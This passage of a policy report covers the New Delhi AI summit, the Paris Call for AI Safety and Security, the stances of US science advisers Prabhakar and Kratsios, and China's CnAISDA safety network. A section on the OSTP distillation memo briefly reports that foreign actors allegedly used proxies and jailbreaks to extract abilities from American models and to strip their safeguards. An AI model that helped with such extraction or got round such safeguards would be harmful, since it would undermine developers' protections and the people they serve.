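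The plan would give Sood real authority over AI policy. The Indian broadcaster Public TV reported that, as Principal Scientific Adviser, he would chair a new AI Governance Group to coordinate the ministries. Britain's chief scientific adviser has no comparable power. But coordinating ministries at home is different from negotiating abroad, and the electronics ministry remained in charge of the summit.

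The office argues for including developing countries mainly because ownership of AI infrastructure is concentrated. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a paper for the same series, argued that a handful of global firms and big cities hold most of the computing power, data and models. India has nearly 20% of the world's data but only 3% of its data-centre capacity. It has less than 5% of the computing power designed for AI, while the United States and China together have over 70%. The paper proposes treating these resources as shared utilities, much as India did with its digital identity and payment systems. The Indian government already rents out time on more than 38,000 AI chips for under 100 rupees an hour, less than half the usual world price.

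Jain also notes an official Indian report's view that access to such resources is critical for reducing AI risks. The paper does not develop this point, but a sensible argument for it is that a country with no chips, no datasets in its own languages and no trained staff cannot check a foreign model for itself, and must take the developer's word that the model is safe there.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics ministry, said AI was probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Sood told Gupta (2026) in an interview that the first AI summit in the Global South reflected the wish of India and others for AI that was "inclusive, safe" and widely beneficial.

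The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "safe" or "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", along with voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and good practice. They named no dangerous capability and set no thresholds.

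That passage is close to India's domestic policy, which favours light regulation and voluntary measures, and the section on access to AI resources resembles Jain's paper. These similarities do not prove that Sood's office wrote any of the text, because the electronics ministry held the same views and access had its own working group. The public record supports the view that the science adviser helped argue for India's themes while another ministry controlled the text.

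Governments that agree on very little endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The United States also endorsed it, shortly after Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, "totally" rejected global governance of AI in a speech. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it refuses binding rules and new international bodies. Britain had refused to sign the Paris text because it was too weak on security, but signed the New Delhi declaration even though it was less specific.

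### Rivals and poorer countries

At Bletchley, the debate over inclusion was about admitting a rival power, which mattered because its own models could do harm. In New Delhi, it was about admitting countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere. The case for including these poorer countries is that their people will live with the effects of models they did not make, and will miss the benefits if they lack chips, data and skills.

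A rival country's presence tends to make the wording of a summit text vaguer, as it probably did at Bletchley. Poorer countries bring new subjects, which leaves less space for each one. The New Delhi summit had both problems.

Critics can point out that fewer than thirty countries came to Bletchley and signed a declaration almost entirely about safety, while around ninety governments and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text, which barely covers safety. Brookings describes the change as a shift from safety to "diffusion", the spread of AI into ordinary use.

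But developing countries probably did not cause most of the shift. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all accepted the Seoul ministers' language on biological weapons and loss of human control. France, a rich country with its own AI industry, dropped "Safety" from the title before India did. The American position also reversed when the Trump administration took office between the Seoul and Paris summits. By 2026 the United States was itself using inclusion as an argument against safety. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Kratsios as arguing that a focus on safety "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy. With the United States opposed, even a smaller summit in 2026 would have struggled to produce a text like Bletchley's.

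The format of the later summits weakened what they said about dangerous capabilities more than the guest list did. Seoul's hosts gave leaders, ministers and companies separate documents, so a country could join the part it agreed with. France and India each used a single statement for everyone, so anything specific about dangerous capabilities had to be acceptable to every government that might sign.

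India's reply to its critics is that safety was part of the programme, if not the declaration. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session on how developing economies could shape safety and standards by acting together. NeGD's *AI Governance Must Be Firmly Rooted in Scientific Evidence and Human Rights* describes another, on the role of science in international AI governance, in which UN secretary-general António Guterres took part. These sessions may have been useful to participants, but they committed no government to anything.

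India's claim to have included the Global South also needs qualification. Only twelve African countries are among the 87 on the list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa is one of them. By contrast, people from more than 170 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Developing countries don't need an invitation to take part at the UN, whereas a summit host can choose its guests and themes. The South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, would prefer to link the two processes, and argues in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the UN dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel could help align summit results with other initiatives.

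### The Paris Call and the next summit

On 9 November 2026 Macron tried a smaller format. About fifty leaders, company executives and researchers attended, at the Élysée Palace or by video, and some signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Call is mostly about the dangers of frontier models, unlike the New Delhi text.

The published lists of signatories to the Paris declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research and civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Japan's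 Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra governments.

The wording differs too. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. Canada may have posted an earlier draft, but the omission is awkward because verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping its promises.

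The signatories made three main commitments:

- **Evaluation.** They will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and share testing tools in a public repository. The text gives a supporting role to the network that links national testing agencies.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks. They will also maintain ways to shut a model down, including while it is in training or in use only inside the company.
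- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise goes further than the earlier government declarations because it covers models that the public never sees. The promise on outside testing is much weaker, and a company could probably keep it without changing its practices. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices".

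The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair. Macron answered that the participants had agreed on priorities and had to act together. That is true of those who signed, but it does not bind the two countries that build most frontier models. The American participant was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not the president's science adviser.

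The Paris Call also reverses New Delhi's trade-off, with much more on safety but far fewer governments behind it. India is not on either list, and Sierra Leone is the only low-income country on the longer one. Britain wants to take the subject to a wider group and plans to bring up international AI standards at the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

Switzerland will host the next full summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has put the scientist Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, in charge of organising it, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, said Switzerland would stress participation by developing countries. The country also wants closer links between rule-making, science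 and the practical use of AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

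## The White House science adviser's position under two presidents

In January 2024 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, said the United States had to try to work with China on AI safety. Two years later her successor, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The tone and priorities had reversed, but Prabhakar was talking about contact between two governments and Kratsios about rules made by international bodies. A government can favour such contact and still oppose international rules, as the Trump administration did in 2026.

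### Prabhakar on working with China

In a Financial Times interview published on 25 January 2024, Prabhakar said the United States and China would cooperate to reduce AI's risks and assess what it could do. "We have to try to work [with Beijing]," she said, and "steps have been taken to engage in that process." Biden and Xi had agreed two months earlier to hold government talks on AI, but the first meeting had not yet taken place.

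She did not say what the steps were. Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) reported that the governments were considering telephone talks in the spring and the White House declined to comment. The public evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that officials were preparing the talks their presidents had promised.

Prabhakar expected the two countries to disagree about values and regulation, but thought they could still agree on wanting technology that was "safe and effective", and on technical and safety standards for AI software. The obstacle was that the tools for assessing models were "very weak today". At Davos that month she told Axios it would be "extremely constructive" to work out how to assess models robustly. This was a sensible place to start, because two governments can agree on how to test whether a model helps to make a pathogen even if they disagree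 about free speech. She conceded nothing on competition, saying that American leadership in the world "depends on American leadership in AI".

American experts were mostly supportive but wanted specific outcomes. Ryan Hass, who led the China centre at Brookings, told the Financial Times that cooperation was "not goodwill or charity; it is a hard-nosed calculation", and that both sides needed to show early results. He and Graham Webster had already cautioned, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, that talks without common objectives could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

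Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that the United States and China probably did not understand each other's systems for testing and certifying AI. He said talks would at least teach officials "who you need to call in an emergency". He thought the two countries could standardise the tests that developers run before release and try to keep AI hacking tools away from private individuals. But he said the United States would not help Beijing "red-team their censorship systems", which means attacking them to find weak points.

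Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies was more doubtful. In Asia News Network's *Hopes expressed for US-China collaboration on AI* (2024), he said that Washington's work with China on safety and its contest with China over chips were on "entirely separate tracks". Because almost nothing could be traded between the two tracks, he expected the talks to reach only a "lowest common denominator", probably on preventing basic harms in the military field.

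In China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Global Times (Zhao, 2024) that AI could become another area of cooperation, as climate change had been. Foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin was less enthusiastic, calling for a coordinated response to AI, "not decoupling, severing of supply chains nor fence-building". He was almost certainly referring to American technology controls, which Prabhakar had kept separate from safety. That supports Gupta's point, because China wanted to discuss the subject that the United States had left out.

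The governments met in Geneva in May, within months as Prabhakar had said they would, but officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists participants from the White House, State and Commerce but does not name OSTP.

### Kratsios on global governance

Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, according to the UN transcript, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He called "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", an ideological fixation that endangered progress. But he warned that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and destabilise relations between states.

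Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, had spoken just before him. Ma wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, and criticised countries that put "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls.

Kratsios repeated the position to a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026. In his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he said the administration was pushing back against global AI governance at the UN, the G7, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and elsewhere. China is not a member of the G7, so fear of Chinese influence cannot be the whole reason for this opposition.

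Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument in New Delhi on 20 February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and described joining international efforts as either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also said that a focus on "speculative risks" protected established companies from competition, and that central control in the name of safety made tyranny more likely. He cited nuclear power as a historical warning, saying the world had abandoned it for decades.

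Kratsios did not explain how central rules would slow useful technology, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. New companies often cannot pay for the lawyers and tests that a rule requires, while large ones can. A single country can repeal a bad rule, and others can learn from its mistake, but a bad global rule applies everywhere and dozens of governments must agree to change it. AI also changes so fast that rules may be out of date before negotiators finish them.

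This is a good argument against a world licensing authority for AI, but a much weaker one against the international work that existed in early 2026, which was nearly all voluntary. Kratsios called such efforts symbolic, but a shared test or a warning about an accident can be useful without binding anyone. Nuclear power also supports his case poorly, because national regulators license reactors. Local rules do little about risks that cross borders, and those risks were the main reason given for inviting China to Bletchley Park.

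UN secretary-general António Guterres gave the opposing view at the summit that morning. He said a new UN expert panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality" (AFP, 2026).

The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the firmness of Kratsios's UN speech, in which he told the UN that it would not dictate American policy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed to a problem with his approach. The administration's own AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but Kratsios wanted to shrink the role of those bodies instead of leading them, which may leave China with more influence over whatever they still do. Axios (2025) noted that the United States might also be outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

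### AI sovereignty and the export programme

Kratsios offered other countries "AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance. In New Delhi he defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and as a country setting its own course. He called complete self-sufficiency, which people often mean by the term, unrealistic for any country, because AI depends on a "stack" of chips, power, data centres, models and applications that is too complex for one to build alone. He told governments to buy the best components now, keep the infrastructure and data under their own control, and let domestic companies develop at the same time.

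The American AI Exports Program is supposed to supply those components. The Commerce and State departments run it, and American companies offer packages that a buyer can combine with local technology. "They build it; it's yours," Kratsios said. A health ministry might buy an American-built data centre, train an open American model further on records in its own language, and keep those records inside the country.

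He announced several forms of support for buyers:

- **Local companies.** A National Champions Initiative will fit partner countries' own firms into the American stack.
- **Money.** The Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other American agencies have started AI programmes for developing countries, as has a new World Bank fund.
- **Skills.** A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers with technical training to help put AI into public services.
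- **Standards.** An AI Agent Standards Initiative will promote industry-led standards for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Only the last of these has much to do with safety. It also shows that Kratsios does not object to common technical standards in principle. Prabhakar had hoped to agree on some with China, but Kratsios wants industry to write them, with American encouragement.

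The programme addresses a real complaint from India's science office, which had argued that poorer countries lack the computing power and data to develop AI. Kratsios offered equipment and ways to pay for it. But a country that owns an American data centre still needs American chips when the first ones become obsolete. Kratsios reminded his hosts that the Biden administration had put countries like India in a "second tier" for AI exports until Trump repealed the rule. A later president could bring back a similar one. Kratsios uses "sovereignty" to mean a country's control over how it uses AI, but that control depends on continued access to a foreign supplier.

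### The memo on copied models

In the same speech, Kratsios said that when competitor nations claimed breakthroughs, American companies recognised "the tell-tale signs of American innovation". He made the accusation formally two months later, on 23 April 2026, when OSTP released the memorandum *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* (NSTM-4).

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to produce similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

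The memo accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In a post on X, quoted by Defense One (2026), Kratsios said they used tens of thousands of proxies, which hide who is asking, along with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He wrote that the resulting products could seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The memo also said that copying let developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

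The memo named no companies, and most of the public evidence came from American developers. Anthropic had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that separating improper copying from ordinary use would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

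It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. Just Security's article favours sanctions but says the public record does not show how central distillation is to any laboratory's work. Kratsios himself argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

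China rejected the charge. Its embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and said China took intellectual property seriously. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry, and asked for more scientific exchange. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as the start of another round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's open models. None of these replies addressed the details in Anthropic's account.

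The memo promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposed no sanctions. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three Chinese companies and sent Beijing a formal message.

The claim about missing safeguards can support either side of the argument over talks. If a copied model keeps the dangerous knowledge but loses the refusals, Americans have a reason to discuss safeguards with the government that regulates the copy's developer. They also have a reason to be careful about what they reveal, because details of how American companies test and protect their models could help someone copy them.

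### Talking to a rival without a global regulator

Risks that cross borders also give the two governments a reason to talk, even if they do not trust each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever companies build them, and that China builds some of the most advanced. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, likewise argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither country could safely race ahead without discussing the gravest risks.

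*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) offers a more self-interested reason for talks. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn about the United States in the same way, so American officials have to decide in advance what they can safely disclose.

Kratsios's arguments against global governance barely apply to such talks. Two governments can exchange warnings without creating a regulator or imposing costs on a start-up in India, and either can withdraw. He did not reject such talks in his speeches at the UN and in New Delhi or in his testimony. At the Security Council he called for "dealmaking and diplomacy", and in New Delhi he hoped that AI sovereignty would lead to "bilateral diplomacy". In both cases, though, he was mainly thinking of countries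 that might buy American technology, and he did not propose safety talks with China.

A smaller country might equally hold the opposite pair of views, wanting UN rules but distrusting private talks between Washington and Beijing because it fears the two would settle matters without it.

By November 2026 the administration was describing its talks with China in terms close to Prabhakar's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new SI Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, nearly what Prabhakar had suggested at Davos. The administration had become willing to discuss risk with China but still did not support the wider regulation that Biden had favoured. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant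 to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Whether the adviser makes the policy

On the largest questions, both advisers followed decisions others had already made. Prabhakar spoke after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks. Before the Senate confirmed Kratsios, Trump had ordered a change of course on AI in January 2025, and Vice President Vance had attacked excessive regulation in Paris that February. In New Delhi, Kratsios credited Vance with moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity", and introduced his own best-known line with "As the Trump Administration has now said many times".

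Similarly, after the president issues a new National Security Strategy, Congress requires the OSTP director to submit a science strategy that supports it. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) describes itself in those terms.

An adviser can still shape what a policy contains. Prabhakar emphasised that testing tools were weak, which was a scientific judgement as much as a diplomatic one. Kratsios has had more formal influence. The copy of the AI Action Plan published by Chiang shows that he signed it with Marco Rubio and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and his office coordinates how agencies carry it out. He also signed the distillation memo, which committed other parts of the government to action. He has been more than a spokesman, but no public evidence shows that he decided whether the United States would talk to China.

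OSTP's documented part in the 2026 talks is very small. *A Closer Look at Who's in the U.S. Delegation to China* (Robles, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kratsios travelled to Beijing in May with the president's delegation. It lists him among the officials at the Great Hall of the People but does not say that he discussed AI with anyone there. No public document gives his office a negotiating role.

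Bessent was leading the American side even before the summit, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries discussed AI in September during consultations on trade and the economy. Including AI in those consultations probably explains the Treasury's lead better than OSTP's expertise does. The restriction on OSTP's spending for bilateral dealings with China may also have made the office a less convenient choice.

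In October Trump gave a large part of the domestic work on AI to another official, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that Clayton would also lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. The United States and China have also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which would need people who can judge a technical warning quickly. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel.

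## China's science ministry and its AI safety network

It is unclear who in China would respond to an urgent warning about an AI model. No Chinese agency both evaluates frontier models and has the authority to act on what it finds. The science ministry (MOST) represented China at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. In 2025 a group of prominent scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a point of contact for foreign safety institutes. By 2026 the foreign ministry was doing the most visible work, setting up an international AI organisation in Shanghai.

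### Why a science ministry went to Bletchley Park

Many parts of the Chinese state have a stake in AI. According to Asia Society, the main civilian ones divide the work roughly as follows.

| Body | Main work on AI | Part in AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| MOST | Research funding and innovation policy | Sent vice ministers to the Bletchley Park and Paris summits |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China abroad, with no control over AI companies | Leads on the United Nations and the new Shanghai organisation |
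| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data, and clears generative AI services | Guided the writing of China's official AI risk framework |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Has research bodies in CnAISDA |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and computing infrastructure | Mostly domestic |

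China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was the obvious choice to represent the country at Bletchley Park, because Britain's science secretary was chairing the ministers' meeting. MOST had also taken an early interest in AI safety. In 2021 one of its advisory bodies published ethical norms for AI, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who also advises the State Council, China's cabinet, chaired that body.

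The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has far more power over Chinese AI companies than the science ministry does, but its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Rishi Sunak was already under attack for inviting China to the Bletchley summit, and inviting the director would have been harder to defend. A science vice minister probably suited the Chinese government too, because the United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit and a fairly junior delegate committed the leadership to less.

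### What Wu Zhaohui said

Wu, the vice minister, spoke at the opening session on 1 November 2023. He said China wanted more dialogue on AI safety and would contribute to an international governance system open to every country. He said countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI". Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he also called on governments to share knowledge and "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms".

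Wu's delegation asked that developing countries have more say in AI governance and that governments give equal weight to development and security, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. It also promoted President Xi's new Global AI Governance Initiative. Wu was therefore presenting a position China's leaders had already settled, much as American science advisers have done for theirs.

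Bill Drexel told Henshall that the remark about equal rights alluded to American restrictions on chip exports. If so, Wu was using a safety summit to raise the subject Washington most wanted to keep out of it. Few governments would deny Wu's principle that every country may develop AI, but they can still disagree about whether it obliges anyone to sell a rival the best chips.

MOST became less prominent after Bletchley Park. One of its vice ministers represented China again in Paris in February 2025, but Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, whose responsibilities include industry and state-owned companies, led the delegation. The foreign ministry led China's side in the 2024 government talks with the United States.

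The foreign ministry can set out principles on safety and sovereignty, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI policy. It relies heavily on outside experts, including those at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue is the institute's founding dean, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its honorary dean.

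MOST has more scientific expertise but little more power over companies. A foreign government that reached an understanding with either ministry would still need the CAC, the industry ministry and probably the security services to carry it out. The officials with the most influence over whether they do may rarely meet foreign negotiators.

### How China's experts built a safety network

The experts who advise the foreign ministry also helped create CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, traces CnAISDA's origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

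Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. Britain and the United States gave them a model to copy by announcing AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists replying to the US-based researcher Max Tegmark welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's Third Plenum endorsed AI safety oversight.

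Several groups then competed for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent China's safety institute. In a September speech at the United Nations, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide describing a Chinese research network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Months passed without an official announcement.

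CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit, hosted by Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, another research body. At a separate panel, Fu explained why China had chosen a network over a single institute. She said it would let everyone take part, share information and join international dialogue, according to *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by Tsinghua CISS, the university centre she leads. Singer and colleagues add that a network spared the government from having to choose one institution over the others. The earlier competition makes their explanation convincing, and it is compatible with Fu's.

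The three best-known people behind CnAISDA have different strengths. Andrew Yao has scientific standing as the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has written him a public letter of praise. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue knows how policy advice reaches the State Council. Fu knows diplomacy and became CnAISDA's public champion, although its website did not mention her.

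CnAISDA's launch document was more specific about extreme risks than most summit texts. It proposed that scientists and governments agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm. It also called for international expert panels to identify and assess risks, and for leading AI countries to help others test systems for safety. The United Nations would be the central forum, and national safety institutes would share good practice and organise discussions of common risks.

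The same document said the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". That goal is hard to reconcile with the case for open source, which Wu had made at Bletchley Park and Fu repeated in Paris. Fu argued that openness gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", the BBC reported. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist on the panel with her, replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to find in DeepSeek's open system than in ChatGPT.

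Both of them had a point, but about different stages. Openness helps researchers find a fault, but it does not help a developer withdraw the model afterwards, because other people already have copies. A government that wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading would have to test them before release, and CnAISDA has no power to require that.

### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes and other bodies. It also advises the Chinese government. Its members include:

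- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID is a surprising member because it had little connection to AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or advocate for AI development among members who are more concerned with safety.

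The network itself does not test models. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was apparently only in English. The network's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

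Several members do run evaluations, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of their tests check whether a model produces material that the government considers harmful to China's image. Others, like tests run by Western agencies, check whether it would advise someone on making a dangerous chemical. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. Zeng also directs a separate institute in Beijing that appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

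A foreign agency that wants to compare test results therefore needs to work with one of these institutions, and CnAISDA can at best introduce them. Singapore has worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses. Similar work would be awkward for an American agency, because in 2025 the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. According to Asia Society, CAISI and other American bodies had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts by mid-2026.

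It is also unclear whom CnAISDA speaks for. Fu said the government supported its creation but did not say which department was responsible. Singer and colleagues thought it could be the National Development and Reform Commission. The ambiguity helps Beijing, which can let well-known scientists discuss red lines abroad without promising to adopt any. Foreign officials get useful contacts but cannot treat what those contacts say as government policy.

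CnAISDA's members may have more influence at home than the network itself. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry drew up a Chinese version of the safety commitments companies had made in Seoul. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed it. In April 2025 China's Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies.

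That language is close to what Yao and Xue had been asking for, but the similarity does not prove that they were responsible for it. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and that economic growth remained its first priority for AI.

In mid-2026, Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network without its own testing. It thought the new talks with Washington could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of member institutions with more authority. That would give CAISI the real counterpart it has lacked since CnAISDA began.

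### The risk documents

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the starting point for a foreign official who wants to know which AI risks China recognises. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued it with the country's computer emergency response centre on 15 September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. It updates a version from September 2024.

The framework covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers loss of human control and introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier AI risks and a natural reference for talks with the United States. The risks it covers overlap heavily with those governments named at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but negotiators would still have to compare how each side measures them.

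The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework two months earlier, in July 2025, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that brings Chinese and Western safety researchers together. The laboratory has less authority than a national standards committee, but it evaluates models itself, so its framework is probably more useful to a foreign scientist who wants to discuss methods. The official framework shows a diplomat what the Chinese state has been willing to endorse.

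For example, SALAD-Bench, a separate set of tests by Chinese scientists, checks whether language models help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation.

The Chinese term for "safety" also means "security", so foreign readers need to be careful with it in Chinese documents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to evaluate their services for safety, but these evaluations focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. The official meaning now clearly includes catastrophic misuse under Framework 2.0, but a foreign government cannot tell from this which tests a particular model has passed.

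### Equal rights and the Shanghai organisation

China's position on who should take part in AI governance has changed little since Wu's speech. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in October 2026 that every country had "the right to possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI development" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*). He said global governance could not become fairer unless developing countries became more capable. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure, with the support of more than 140 countries.

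This sounds like Michael Kratsios's offer of "AI sovereignty" in New Delhi, except that China describes independent development as the goal. The larger disagreement with Washington is about institutions. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, a position Guo repeated in Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

China has nevertheless created a new organisation outside the UN system. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the plan at the APEC summit that November.

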